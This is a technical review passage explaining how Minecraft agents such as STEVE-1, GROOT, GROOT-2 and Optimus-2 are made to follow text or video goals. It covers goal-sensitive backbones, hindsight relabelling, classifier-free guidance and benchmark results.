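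### Putting the goal into the image layers

The remedy has two parts. One is a "goal-sensitive backbone", which lets the goal affect how the network processes the image. (The backbone is the part of the network that turns the picture into features.) A convolutional network, the type used here, represents a picture as a stack of maps called channels. Each channel shows where in the picture some pattern occurs, such as an edge, a patch of bark or, in later layers, perhaps something like a woolly body. Cai and colleagues replaced six blocks of a standard network with blocks that work as follows:

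1. Two convolution layers process the incoming maps x and produce new maps x̂.
2. Two ordinary layers turn the goal vector g into a list ĝ, with one number for each channel.
3. The block rescales the new maps by these numbers and adds the old maps back in:

x′ = σ(ĝ) ⊙ x̂ + x

The function σ maps each number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies each channel by its own number. If the goal is sheep, a channel that responds to wool might keep 90% of its strength and one that responds to bark only 10%. A different goal could reverse this, so later layers would receive different features from the same picture. Each channel's multiplier is the same across the whole map, so the goal selects kinds of pattern, not places in the picture. Adding x back ensures that a block cannot erase what earlier blocks found. The network still receives the goal vector at the end, along with the previous action and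 extra readings such as the agent's position and the game blocks next to it.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier robot policies had also fed the instruction into several image layers. They combined this with a prediction of how many steps remain until the agent achieves its goal, which they call the horizon. In a finished recording of length T, the horizon at step t is T − t, so the policy can train with the true number as an additional input. During play the true number is unknown, so a separate part of the network estimates it from the picture and the goal. Cai and colleagues sorted horizons into 16 ranges, from "under 10 steps" to "200 or more".

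During play, the program subtracts a small constant from the estimate before passing it to the policy:

ĥ = max(h̃ − c, 0)

Here h̃ is the estimate and c is the constant, which Cai and colleagues set to 3. Subtracting c makes the policy act as if the goal were a little closer than predicted, which they think encourages actions that finish the task quickly. Subtracting too much hurts performance, perhaps because no agent could finish in so short a time.

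The horizon probably helps because it makes the labels more precise. VPT was not pursuing sheep in these recordings, so it may have wandered for a long time before it came across one, and all of that wandering is labelled "sheep". Moments labelled "sheep, in under 10 steps" mostly show an agent approaching a sheep or hitting it. The program steers the policy towards these purposeful parts of its data by setting a short horizon.

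### What each part contributed

The table shows success rate, then precision, both as percentages averaged over the goals in each group. The last row is the precision of an agent that ignores its goal, calculated from the number of goals.

| Agent | Plains | Flat | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 25 / 23 | 18 / 14 | 15 / 13 |
| With horizon prediction only | 31 / 22 | 31 / 28 | 18 / 15 |
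| With goal-sensitive backbone only | 32 / 43 | 36 / 36 | 19 / 17 |
| With both | 55 / 70 | 57 / 50 | 30 / 29 |
| Precision if the goal is ignored | 25 | 9–11 | 8 |

The effects of the two parts differ most clearly in Plains. Horizon prediction alone made the agent complete the requested task a little more often, but precision stayed at the level of an agent that ignores its goal. The goal-sensitive backbone alone raised success by about the same amount and nearly doubled precision. In Flat, however, horizon prediction alone also doubled precision, so the two parts' effects are not always this distinct.

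Together the two parts added 30 points to the success rate on Plains, although separately they added only 6 and 7. This is probably because an estimate of the steps remaining does little to help the agent choose between a sheep and a tree unless the estimate differs between them, which requires image features that reflect the goal. The paper's introduction reports a 27% gain in success from horizon prediction, somewhat more than its tables show. On Plains, removing horizon prediction from the full agent lowered the success rate by 20 points.

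Memory also helped. The full agent chose its actions without a recurrent network, a component that carries information from one step to the next. Adding one raised success on Plains from 55% to 65% but left precision about the same, at 67%. Without horizon prediction, the agent with memory reached only 39%.

All the networks in the table learned from the same kind of demonstrations with the same goal labels. Changing only the backbone raised precision on Plains from 23% to 43%, so the recordings must have contained information about the goal that the standard network failed to use. The likely explanation for VPT's pickaxe results is different, because its captions contained little information about the action. Eysenbach and colleagues argued that a more powerful network cannot fix flaws in the data, but the standard network here was not yet limited by its data. The captioned version of VPT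 also received its text after the image network had processed the images, which may have weakened its instructions too, although it had a large transformer after that point to combine the two.

Cai and colleagues also had an agent trained only on Plains hunt sheep, cows and pigs in Flat, among wolves and other animals it had never met. It succeeded in 58% of episodes, compared with 63% for an agent trained in Flat, but its precision was much higher, at 83% compared with 49%. The researchers take this as a sign that the agent generalises well to new scenes. The Plains agent may also have had fewer habits to resist, since none of its recordings had been selected for killing a wolf.

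### A short list of goals

The agent can choose from a list of goals, but the experiments don't test whether it can follow a paraphrase, let alone a new task. Cai and colleagues turn each goal into a vector with MineCLIP's text encoder, so a user could type in any sentence. But the models they released for Plains were trained on four goals, so the network only has to tell four vectors apart.

The list also depends on what VPT does unprompted. Filtering its play yields few demonstrations of tasks it rarely completes and none of tasks it never completes. The method therefore makes VPT's existing habits available on request but does not add new skills. Cai and colleagues left out crafting actions, so their agent could not have attempted the pickaxe test. They suggest that a model such as CLIP, which matches images with text, could label ordinary video with goals. This would remove the dependence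 on VPT's play but bring back the problem of inaccurate labels.

Even on this short list, about three in ten of the tasks the best agent completed on Plains were tasks it had not been asked to do. In Forest, the share was about seven in ten.

### Benchmarks that give the task away

In the snowy plain experiment, moving one task to a different landscape improved the results even though the method was no better, because the agent no longer needed the goal to tell which task was meant. Cai and colleagues built this two-landscape version to mimic Meta-World, where the scene usually shows the task. A high score on such a benchmark, or on some of the LIBERO tasks, does not show that the agent needed its instruction.

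More varied scenery does not necessarily solve this. *Towards Evaluating Generalist Agents* (2023) introduced *MCU*, a Minecraft benchmark that varies the landscape, the weather and the player's condition within a single task, which tests whether a skill works in new surroundings. But if the agent always started the wood task with an axe and the sheep task with a sword, it could still tell the tasks apart in any weather. To make the instruction necessary, a benchmark has to give different instructions from the same starting situations and record both whether the agent completes the instructed task and which other tasks it completes.

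## STEVE-1: exaggerating the effect of the instruction (2023)

Players' commentary gave VPT little information about what they would do next, and filtering VPT's own play limited users to a short list of goals. Lifshitz and colleagues tried to avoid both problems with STEVE-1. They turned VPT into an agent that accepts open-ended written requests, and trained it on goals taken from later moments in the same recording instead of on players' speech. The agent still tended to act on habit, so they also exaggerated the goal's effect during play.

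### Video clips as goals

STEVE-1 relies on MineCLIP, a model that matches Minecraft video with text. *MineDojo* (2022), which introduced MineCLIP, collected 640,000 pairs of YouTube clips and transcripts. A program searched transcripts for the names of the game's creatures, blocks and items, then cut a clip of 8 to 16 seconds around a random moment in the matching speech. MineCLIP converts 16 video frames or a piece of text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Training moved the embeddings of matching pairs closer together and mismatched pairs further apart, so footage of a player chopping a tree should end up near the words "chop a tree".

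These pairs are probably about as loose as VPT's captions, since they also come from people talking while they play. But MineCLIP only has to learn which words tend to go with which pictures, whereas VPT had to learn from its captions which words go with which key presses.

STEVE-1 represents a goal as the MineCLIP embedding of 16 consecutive frames, or 0.8 seconds of play. The policy multiplies this embedding by a learned matrix, adds a learned constant, and adds the result to the image network's output just before the transformer. The captioned version of VPT received its text at the same point. STEVE-1 therefore has no equivalent of the goal-sensitive backbone. Its advantage over the captioned agent must come mainly from the training data and how it uses its action probabilities.

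### Labelling play with what happened next

The training goals come from hindsight relabelling. Lifshitz and colleagues used a version in which the goal changes several times within one sequence:

1. The program takes a stretch of 640 frames, or 32 seconds, from a recording.
2. It jumps ahead by a random number of frames between 15 and 200, which is at most 10 seconds.
3. It assigns the MineCLIP embedding of the clip at that point, as the goal, to every frame it has just jumped over.
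4. It repeats the jump and the labelling until it reaches the end of the stretch.

A stretch has about six goals on average, so the network is trained on many examples of a player finishing one goal and starting another. Training is otherwise ordinary behaviour cloning.

A goal of this kind is more closely tied to actions than a caption is. If a clip shows a log breaking off a tree, the player must have faced the tree and held down the attack button. A player who says "let's get some wood" may get it a minute later, or never. With the goal embedding in place of ℓ in Bayes' rule, p(ℓ|a,o) differs more between useful and useless actions, which gives the instruction more weight against the habit. Hindsight relabelling also needs no human labellers, so every frame of a recording can have a goal.

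When the goal is further in the future, more of the labelled actions have little to do with the eventual outcome. Lifshitz and colleagues tried placing the goal at most 100, 200, 300 or 400 frames ahead, and performance was best with a maximum of around 200.

Even when the goal is close in time, learning to predict a player's actions doesn't ensure that the agent learns which actions achieve the goal. If a player looks at the sky and then chops a tree, the recording becomes an example of looking at the sky with chopping as the goal. Eysenbach and colleagues' objection to imitating relabelled recordings therefore still applies. The program also picks its goals at random, so some of them probably show nothing more purposeful than a player walking across a field.

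The recordings contained 54 million frames, about a month of play. OpenAI's contractors produced 39 million of them while building houses or trying to make a diamond pickaxe. VPT agents generated the other 15 million. To make the generated play more varied, Lifshitz and colleagues switched at random between two versions of VPT, on average every 50 seconds, and turned the agent by a random angle about every 38 seconds. They wanted examples of an agent suddenly changing task because they expected these to make STEVE-1 easier to steer. After such a change, the preceding frames are a poorer guide to the next action, so the network gains more accuracy from using the goal.

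The team fine-tuned VPT's 248-million-parameter model for 160 million frames, or just under three passes through the data. They put the cost at $60, the price in May 2023 of renting a machine with eight graphics processors for 12 hours. The cost was so low because VPT and MineCLIP already existed, and the fine-tuning took only about 1% as much computing as training VPT had.

### From words to clips

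A user can give STEVE-1 a video clip directly as its goal. The policy was trained only on embeddings of video clips, and MineCLIP places the embeddings of matching text and video near each other but not at the same point. A separate text-to-goal model therefore turns a written request into an embedding that resembles a clip's.

A small network, a conditional variational autoencoder, learned to convert text embeddings into clip embeddings. To train it, Lifshitz and colleagues wrote labels for 2,000 clips totaling only 27 minutes. They obtained another 8,000 instructions from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, and used MineCLIP to find the five best-matching clips for each of the 10,000 texts. Many clips fit the same sentence, so the network draws a plausible clip embedding at random.

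Some of the automatically matched clips showed a player hitting a block without breaking it. When the team gave STEVE-1 clips like these as goals, it avoided breaking blocks. The agent was responding to its goal, but the goal poorly described what the user wanted. The team corrected this by taking each matched clip from eight frames later, when the block was more likely to break.

The researchers also tested whether the agent could handle words that the text-to-goal model had never seen. They removed every instruction containing "dirt" or "dig", about a tenth of the total, and retrained that model. STEVE-1 could still dig holes and collect dirt on request, although its performance fell slightly on all tasks. Most of its ability to interpret language therefore seems to come from MineCLIP. When the agent fails at such simple requests, it is probably not because it can't interpret the words.

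### Amplifying the difference the goal makes

Despite the closer tie between goals and actions, Lifshitz and colleagues found that the policy "often fails to follow its instruction" and falls back on VPT's habits. This may be partly because, as with VPT's captions, the picture alone is enough to predict most actions.

To strengthen the goal's effect, the team borrowed classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans had introduced for image generators. The technique needs a network that can act both with and without a goal. During training, the program therefore withholds the goal 10% of the time, so that the network also learns p(a|o), the habit in its training data. During play, the program runs the network both ways on every frame. Each run gives a score, called a logit, for every possible action, and the program combines the two sets of scores:

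logits = (1 + λ) · conditional − λ · unconditional

The conditional logits are computed with the goal, and λ is a number the user chooses. At λ = 0, the agent uses the conditional logits unchanged. The right-hand side can be rearranged as conditional + λ · (conditional − unconditional), so the program takes the change the goal made to each score and adds it another λ times.

Logits are logarithms of probabilities, apart from a constant that cancels out, so adding them amounts to multiplying probabilities. Written with an instruction ℓ, the guided policy is

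π_λ(a|o,ℓ) ∝ π(a|o,ℓ) · [π(a|o,ℓ) / p(a|o)]^λ

where ∝ means "proportional to", because the program rescales the results to add up to 1. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets equals p(ℓ|a,o) / p(ℓ|o). The divisor is the same for every action and drops out in the rescaling, which leaves

π_λ(a|o,ℓ) ∝ p(a|o) · p(ℓ|a,o)^(1+λ)

The habit still counts once, but the evidence from the instruction now counts 1 + λ times. A program that estimated p(ℓ|a,o) would be a classifier, since it would guess the instruction from the action. Subtracting one set of logits from the other has the same effect without training a classifier, which is why the technique is called classifier-free guidance.

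In the invented pickaxe data, players made nine stone pickaxes for every wooden one, and the caption "wooden pickaxe" was 1.5 times as common on wooden crafts as on stone ones. With guidance, the odds of a wooden pickaxe become

(1/9) × 1.5^(1+λ)

At λ = 0 the odds of making a wooden pickaxe are 1.5 to 9, or a 14% chance, as before. At λ = 5 the caption's factor is 1.5⁶, about 11.4, which is just enough to outweigh the nine-to-one habit, and the chance rises to 56%. At λ = 7 the factor is 1.5⁸, about 25.6, and the chance is 74%. The agent is no longer imitating its data, because players in the recordings made a wooden pickaxe only 14% of the time after that caption. The captions, and the network's knowledge of them, are as loose as before.

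A real agent makes such a choice through many small actions, and guidance applies to each. If a goal makes turning towards a tree 10% more likely relative to turning away, then guidance at λ = 6 increases that factor from 1.1 to 1.1⁷, or about 1.9. Over hundreds of frames, that could be enough for the agent to chop trees instead of wandering past them.

### No effect to amplify, or too much

Guidance can't help if the instruction has no effect on the network. The conditional and unconditional logits are then identical, and the formula returns the same logits for any λ. If the caption were equally common on both kinds of pickaxe, the agent would still make a wooden one 10% of the time. Guidance also can't help a robot policy that has learned to ignore its text because the scene always revealed the task.

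Guidance also amplifies errors. Suppose the caption appears with 20% of the wooden pickaxes players craft and 30% of the stone ones, perhaps because players mostly mention wooden pickaxes when replacing them with something better. Asking for a wooden pickaxe then lowers the chance that the agent crafts one from 10% to 7% without guidance, and to 1% at λ = 5.

Even a helpful instruction can do harm if λ is too large. Suppose the agent has a third option, throwing its materials on the ground, which it does once in 10,000 times. The network was trained on too few examples of this to estimate the caption's frequency reliably, and its estimate happens to be 60%, compared with 20% for stone and 30% for wooden crafts.

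| λ | Wooden pickaxe, two options | Wooden pickaxe, three options | Materials thrown away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 14% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 36% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 56% | 54% | 3% |
| 7 | 74% | 62% | 16% |
| 10 | 91% | 32% | 65% |

When λ is small, the stray action stays rare because the habit makes it so unlikely. But as λ increases, the effect of its factor of 3 grows faster than that of the wooden pickaxe's factor of 1.5, and by λ = 10 the agent throws its materials away most of the time.

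STEVE-1's performance followed a similar curve. The amounts of wood and dirt it collected peaked with λ between about 5 and 7, then declined. Lifshitz and colleagues do not explain the decline, but a likely cause is that a high λ exaggerates the model's errors about rare actions. VPT's action format, which STEVE-1 shares, has 8,461 button combinations, most of which players seldom or never press. Raising λ thus weakens the habit's protection against senseless actions.

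### How much guidance helped

With a well-chosen λ, STEVE-1 collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as it did without guidance. Lifshitz and colleagues write that guidance improves performance by "orders of magnitude", but a factor of 15 is only slightly more than one order of magnitude. Guidance still made a larger difference than any other design choice they report, so hindsight goals were evidently not enough on their own.

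Another test compared an agent whose goal was sometimes withheld during training with one that always received its goal. At λ = 0, the agent that always received its goal was slightly better on a few measures. Only the other agent could use a higher λ, and setting it to 3 made that agent two to three times as good at collecting items but made little difference to how far it travelled.

The table shows the effect of guidance alongside STEVE-1's advantage over two versions of VPT, one with no instruction and one with the spoken captions. Each figure is how many times as much STEVE-1 collected, or how many times as far it travelled.

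| Measure | Against STEVE-1 without guidance | Against VPT without instructions | Against VPT with captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 7.5 | 75 | 3.3 |
| Wood | 15 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Seeds | 23 | 22 | 8.1 |
| Distance | 1.7 | 4.3 | 2.2 |

The comparison favours the captioned agent, because its figures come from five-minute episodes in the VPT paper, while STEVE-1 had only two and a half minutes. Lifshitz and colleagues ran only 10 episodes for each instruction, compared with 1,000 in the VPT paper, so their averages are much less certain. They also counted the most items STEVE-1 held at any moment, which could miss some it had already used.

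VPT seldom collects dirt, so the factor of 75 is due as much to VPT's low baseline as to STEVE-1's performance. Guidance increased distance travelled the least, probably because VPT already explored by default, so there was less of a habit to overcome.

Guidance made a larger difference to wood collection than switching from unprompted VPT to STEVE-1 with guidance. If the two comparisons used similar prompts, STEVE-1 without guidance collected only about a third as much wood when asked for it as unprompted VPT did. Fine-tuning on house-building and other play may have weakened the tree-chopping habit, and without guidance, the goal had too little effect to make up for it.

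When its instruction was unrelated to an item, STEVE-1 also collected less of that item than VPT did without instructions. This is better evidence of steerability than collecting a lot of wood, which an agent that chops trees regardless of its instruction could also do.

### Tasks it confused

Lifshitz and colleagues tested STEVE-1 on 11 short tasks, giving each as a clip and checking which of the 11 activities the agent then carried out. They first measured how close its play came to each goal in MineCLIP's embeddings. By that measure, the agent confused digging with getting dirt, and swimming with going underwater. Because MineCLIP had also supplied the goals, the measure was not fully independent, so the team watched the videos and judged success themselves. In three cases, they found that STEVE-1 did another activity more than the one in the clip. It broke wood more than leaves, explored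 more than it swam, and swam more than it went underwater.

These errors do not all have the same cause. Digging produces dirt, so an agent that does one will often do the other without making a mistake. Breaking wood instead of leaves looks more like habit, since players usually attack a tree to get its wood. Swimming instead of diving could also be habit, or MineCLIP may represent the two clips similarly.

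Similarly, when given a clip of someone punching a cow, STEVE-1 might run to the nearest animal and punch it, even if it isn't a cow. Lifshitz and colleagues relate this to goal misgeneralisation, but point out that it can be useful when there is no cow nearby. They noticed fewer such mistakes as they trained on more data. An agent asked to look up and punch a tree often looked up and punched the air when it had little training, but walked to a tree first after more training.

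More training helped some tasks more than others. Seed collection and distance hardly improved after 20 million frames, while wood and dirt collection stayed roughly level until 60 million and then rose quickly. Baker and colleagues had expected more data and computing to make their captioned agent more steerable. This was true of STEVE-1 for some tasks, although it had much better goals to learn from.

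### The wording of a request

The amount of dirt STEVE-1 collected depended heavily on how the team asked for it. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Request | Average dirt collected |
|---|---|
| "break a flower" | 0.7 (−0.2 to 1.6) |
| "collect seeds" | 2.7 (0.9 to 4.5) |
| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 (2.8 to 5.0) |
| "get dirt" | 9.2 (5.7 to 12.7) |
| Five phrases strung together, among them "get dirt", "dig hole" and "gather a ton of dirt" | 26.7 (19.9 to 33.5) |

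The long request gives a person no more information than "get dirt" does, but it nearly tripled the amount of dirt collected. The team describes this as a doubling, which doesn't match the paper's figures. Similar rewording produced 1.6 times as much wood and 3.3 times as many seeds. The team took the idea from users of image generators, who improve their pictures by stringing together related phrases. Repetition may move the text embedding further from other activities and closer to typical clips of digging, though the team did not test this.

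This makes disobedience harder to diagnose. If STEVE-1 wanders off after "get dirt", it may have the skill and be able to overcome the habit, but have received a goal embedding that represents the task poorly. STEVE-1 also often did better with video clips than with text, which suggests that the text-to-goal model loses information, although clips may just be more precise than short sentences.

In *Preference Goal Tuning*, Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024) searched for better goals without using words. They let STEVE-1 attempt a task about a hundred times, then picked the attempts with the highest and lowest rewards. They kept the policy fixed and adjusted only the goal embedding, making the actions in the good attempts more likely and those in the bad attempts less likely. Over 17 tasks, the average relative improvement was 81.6%, or 36.9% when they changed details such as the landscape or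 the tools.

Since the policy stayed the same, it must already have been able to do better than its original prompts allowed. Tasks with very low starting scores inflate the average gains, though. One success rate rose from 4.2% to 21.8%, a relative gain of 419%. STEVE-1 never succeeded at two of the tasks, before or after the prompts changed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a policy that succeeds at least occasionally, because it learns from good attempts.

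### One step at a time

STEVE-1 almost never succeeded when the team asked it directly to build a tower or make wooden planks from nothing. The team then split each task in two, a technique called prompt chaining. The goal was a clip of collecting dirt or breaking wood for the first 1,500 frames, then a clip of building a tower or crafting planks for the next 1,500. With prompt chaining, the agent built a tower in 50% of episodes and made planks in 70%.

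STEVE-1 could do both parts, so its failures on direct requests were not due to a lack of building or crafting skill. They also don't show that habit overrode the request, because a clip of someone placing the last block of a tower doesn't show that the builder first had to dig for dirt. STEVE-1 had also trained only with goals up to 10 seconds away. With chaining, a person supplies the missing plan. Chaining worked only when both steps succeeded, and its results improved steadily with training.

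The same 10-second limit helps explain why Lifshitz and colleagues could not get the agent to obtain a diamond or build a house. The agent also struggled with more complex crafting, such as making a boat or a bookcase.

### The case for habit

The habits that compete with the instruction also give STEVE-1 many of its skills. To test this, Lifshitz and colleagues repeated their training starting from three versions of VPT and from a network with random parameters. The random network learned to collect dirt fairly well, which takes little more than looking down and holding a button, but it could not find and chop down trees. All the VPT-based agents could, and the best one started from the version that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to make diamond pickaxes.

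That version has some of the strongest habits. Jucys and colleagues found, for example, that it almost always attacks a tree in front of it. Its success as a starting point suggests that an instruction can steer an agent with strong habits if it can take effect before the agent commits to a target. Lifshitz and colleagues attribute the version's advantage to the large amount of computing used in its earlier training.

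The experiment used only 100 million training frames and one way of specifying goals, so it doesn't prove that every agent needs pretrained habits. In *GROOT*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a Minecraft agent from scratch to follow longer videos, and it did learn to collect wood.

GROOT still acquired habits. In some tasks it mixed the requested activity with travelling around, so the team used the STEVE-1 formula to subtract the logits it produced for a video of aimless travel. A λ of about 1.5 was enough, compared with about 6.5 for STEVE-1. The team suspects that STEVE-1 needs a larger λ because VPT's original training, which had no goals, left its action probabilities too evenly spread. This is a guess, since the two agents differ in many other ways.

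### What STEVE-1 left open

Lifshitz and colleagues did not repeat VPT's crafting test, in which the agent had materials for both pickaxes and made the wrong one. They list a wooden pickaxe among the items STEVE-1 can make if it is facing a crafting table and has the materials, but they give no success rate and do not say whether it could have made a stone pickaxe instead. The invented example, with its 56% and 74%, therefore illustrates what guidance can do in principle, but nobody has shown that guidance solved the original problem.

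It is also unclear how much of the improvement over the captioned agent came from better goals and how much from guidance, because the team did not try guidance with VPT's captions. In the invented data, guidance works even with loose captions, but real captions contain errors that guidance would also amplify.

### STEVE-1 as a baseline

STEVE-1 became a standard point of comparison. *MINESTUDIO* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for developing Minecraft agents, includes it as a ready-made model alongside VPT. Later scores for STEVE-1 vary widely.

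In *HiSTEVE 1.0*, Tang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 20 short tasks, with three attempts at each. STEVE-1 and VPT had identical scores in every group: 20% for mining, 13.3% for killing animals or monsters, 0% for crafting and 6.7% for smelting. On another set of tasks, STEVE-1 averaged 4.4% and VPT 4.8%. Taken at face value, these scores mean that giving STEVE-1 an instruction did not improve its performance. The researchers' own agent, which uses a much larger vision-language model and a separate planner, averaged 85% on the 20 tasks.

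But 60 attempts is a small sample, and if the four groups were equal in size, each of the older agents succeeded six times. *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026) reports a clear difference on its own single-task test, where VPT succeeded in 4.2% of attempts and STEVE-1 in 19.7%. JARVIS-VLA, a newer agent built on a vision-language model, reached 45.5%. STEVE-1's scores can change severalfold with the wording of the request or the value of λ, so differences between benchmarks are unsurprising. A low success rate also doesn't show whether the agent followed its habit or attempted the right task and failed.

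Better evidence that the method works comes from a simpler game. *CrafterDojo* (2025) rebuilt VPT, MineCLIP and STEVE-1 for Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which making an item takes a single action. In its test, the agent started with the materials for an item, such as three pieces of wood and one stone for a stone sword, and had only 10 steps to make it. The instructed agent consistently beat the uninstructed one. The gap was widest for stone tools and furnaces, which the uninstructed agent rarely made by chance. This is close to the crafting test that STEVE-1 never had, but easier, because the agent doesn't have to drag materials into place with a mouse.

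Such agents still fail at long tasks on their own. In *CrafterDojo*, the instructed agent succeeded in 0%, 0% and 1% of attempts at three longer tasks that began with an empty inventory. When a planner chose each instruction, it succeeded in 44%, 46% and 7%. *VistaWise* (2025) cites Minecraft results in which STEVE-1 reached the earliest milestones toward a diamond in 4% of attempts and never reached the later ones. Researchers now often use STEVE-1 to carry out steps that a language model has planned. *MineEvolve* (2026), for example, compares planning methods on 70 tasks, and all the methods built on STEVE-1 use the same policy to execute their plans.

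## Showing instead of telling: Minecraft agents that take videos or images as goals (2023–2026)

STEVE-1 accepts a 0.8-second video clip as its goal. A clip that short can show a result, such as a log breaking off a tree, but not how the player got there. Cai and colleagues make a similar point about a picture of a finished house, which doesn't show how anyone built it. Their 2023 agent, GROOT, takes a longer video as its instruction. A person records a few seconds of a task, and GROOT is meant to do the same task in another part of the Minecraft world.

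### How GROOT turns a video into a goal

GROOT consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses a 128-frame video (6.4 seconds) into a goal embedding. The decoder is the policy, which predicts the next action from that embedding and the frames so far. During training, the encoder processes a whole stretch of play and the decoder has to reproduce the player's actions in that same stretch frame by frame, so nobody needs to label anything. To use the agent, a person supplies a video and the decoder acts in a new scene.

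STEVE-1 adds its goal to the image features once, whereas GROOT has an extra layer in each of its decoder's four blocks that draws information from the goal embedding. Cai and colleagues consider this necessary because a video can show several steps, and the policy has to infer from the past frames which steps remain.

The training loss has two parts:

−Σ log π(a|o,g) + 0.01 · Σ KL(q(g | whole clip), p(g | clip so far))

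The first part is ordinary behaviour cloning with the goal embedding g as an input. In the second part, q is the distribution over embeddings that the encoder produces from the whole clip, and p is the distribution that a similar network predicts from the frames so far.

The behaviour-cloning loss stops the decoder from ignoring the embedding. Cai and colleagues give the example of a player who stands in front of a tree with an axe and may either chop it or walk around it. The decoder can't tell which from the past frames, but the encoder also receives the later ones. If half the players chop, a decoder without the embedding has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, at that choice, while one that uses it can have almost none. A label such as "sheep" or "logs" could reduce the loss by about that much over an entire recording. An embedding of the whole clip can reduce the loss much more, because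 it can help wherever the player had a choice.

The KL part has the opposite effect, because it penalises any information in the embedding that the past frames don't already provide. With too much weight on it, the encoder would give every video the same embedding, and the decoder would fall back on its habit. *GROOT-2* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this "posterior collapse". With too little weight, the embedding can store the player's movements, and the decoder replays them largely regardless of its surroundings. The paper calls this "mechanical imitation" and gives the example of an agent that copies the movements from a video of someone digging for diamonds and walks into lava because it is in a different cave.

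The weight of 0.01 is a compromise between the two. Over 10 episodes per task, GROOT collected twice as much seagrass and 1.5 times as much wood as a version trained without the KL term, but was no better with a bow. Cai and colleagues suggest that this is because finding trees or seagrass requires adapting to the terrain, whereas shooting an arrow doesn't.

### Tests against STEVE-1 and VPT

Cai and colleagues had the agents and three experienced players attempt 30 tasks, such as collecting wood, shearing sheep and building a snow golem. Ten other players compared pairs of recordings and judged which was better. After 1,500 comparisons, GROOT was rated 150 points above STEVE-1, the best earlier agent, which corresponds to winning about 70% of comparisons between the two. The human players were rated far above all the agents, and all three versions of VPT ranked low because they take no instructions.

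GROOT's advantage was largest in building and tool use, where the order of steps matters, while STEVE-1 was better at crafting. GROOT built a snow golem in 60% of attempts, and often failed because it selected the wrong item from the row at the bottom of the screen. STEVE-1 made the same mistake, which shows a lack of skill rather than a tendency to ignore the goal.

In another test, the agents received a video of digging down, then one of digging sideways at the depth where diamonds occur. GROOT stayed level for a long time and found diamonds in 4 of 25 runs. STEVE-1 soon dug down to the unbreakable rock at the bottom of the world and found none. Four successes are too few for a precise comparison, but the difference in how the agents dug is consistent with STEVE-1's shorter goal clips, since it is hard to show in 0.8 seconds that an agent should keep digging at the same height.

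Three people recorded six videos for each task, and the team picked the most suitable one. Cai and colleagues found GROOT "quite sensitive" to the choice of video, much as STEVE-1 is sensitive to the wording of a request.

### Text, clip or video

For GROOT-2, Cai and colleagues added written labels to about 35% of the recordings. A text encoder turns each label into an embedding, from which the policy learns to reproduce the recorded actions. Another loss term trains the video encoder to assign a high probability to that text embedding when given the same recording. This encourages the video embedding to keep what a person would mention, such as the animal, and drop details such as exact steps.

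They tested the agents on 100 tasks in eight groups, with 30 attempts at each task. The table shows success rates for five of the groups. The last column averages all eight, weighted by the number of tasks in each.

| Agent and type of goal | Hunt | Ride | Craft | Interact | Plant | All 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, no goal | 20% | 7% | 4% | 21% | 22% | 11% |
| STEVE-1, text | 9% | 54% | 5% | 53% | 33% | 17% |
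| STEVE-1, short clip | 10% | 38% | 6% | 40% | 43% | 18% |
| GROOT, video | 28% | 26% | 15% | 57% | 75% | 30% |
| GROOT-2, text | 43% | 46% | 18% | 55% | 75% | 40% |
| GROOT-2, video | 48% | 51% | 27% | 63% | 77% | 43% |

The choice of agent affected performance more than the type of goal did. Overall, STEVE-1 performed about equally well with text and short clips, as did GROOT-2 with text and video. But GROOT-2 was clearly better at crafting when given a video instead of text, perhaps because crafting needs a series of precise mouse movements that a short sentence doesn't describe.

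VPT, given no goal, hunted successfully twice as often as STEVE-1 did when asked to hunt. An agent that takes instructions can therefore be worse at a task than the model it started from, which acts only on learned habits.

GROOT-2's gains over GROOT support the idea that video alone left the goal poorly defined. In the hunting tasks, GROOT kept repeating the attack movement, while GROOT-2 followed the animal. GROOT was responding to its video in those episodes, but to the wrong aspect of it. GROOT-2's success rate may also have been higher because its extra labels named activities similar to the test tasks.

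### Optimus-2: words again, with a language model in the policy

*Optimus-2* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025) returned to written goals. Its planner, based on OpenAI's GPT-4V, splits a request into short written steps, and a policy called GOAP carries them out.

They argue that earlier policies compress the goal into a single embedding and simply add it to the image features, and that this link is too weak for freely worded requests. That description fits STEVE-1, but they also apply it to GROOT, whose decoder uses the goal in every block. Their other criticism is that earlier policies model how the goal relates to the image but not how the agent's last action produced that image.

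GOAP combines the three kinds of information as follows:

1. An image network splits the current frame into patches, and an attention layer adjusts the patch features using the action.
2. A second module condenses the history of frames and actions into a fixed number of "behaviour tokens". It merges similar neighbouring moments, so the history doesn't grow with the length of play.
3. A vision-language model with 1.3 billion parameters receives the written step, the current image and the behaviour tokens together.
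4. VPT, attached at the end, converts the model's output into key presses and mouse movements.

Training combines behaviour cloning with a KL penalty for departing from what VPT would do without a goal. The penalty is meant to pass on VPT's knowledge, but it also passes on VPT's habits. A policy that minimised this loss perfectly would output a weighted average of the instructed behaviour in the data and VPT's uninstructed behaviour. In the invented pickaxe example, precise captions gave a 91% chance of a wooden pickaxe and the habit alone gave 10%. If the penalty had a tenth of the weight of the cloning loss, the chance would be 84%, so the habit reduces instruction-following only slightly as long as the labels are good.

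Li and colleagues got good labels by having STEVE-1 attempt written tasks and keeping only the recordings where it succeeded quickly enough. They combined the resulting 25,000 videos, which covered eight tasks, with the recordings by OpenAI's contractors. When GOAP was trained on the contractor recordings alone, it collected 89% less stone.

The policy collected more of all four test items than its rivals. The figures are averages per attempt, over at least 30 attempts.

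| Item | VPT with captions | STEVE-1 | GROOT | GOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | 2.6 | 11.0 | 14.3 | 15.0 |
| Seeds | 0.8 | 5.1 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| Dirt | 9.2 | 10.0 | 19.7 | 26.7 |
| Stone | 0.0 | 3.2 | 19.0 | 25.7 |

All four items are among the eight tasks in the generated training data, so GOAP had an advantage here that was unrelated to its design.

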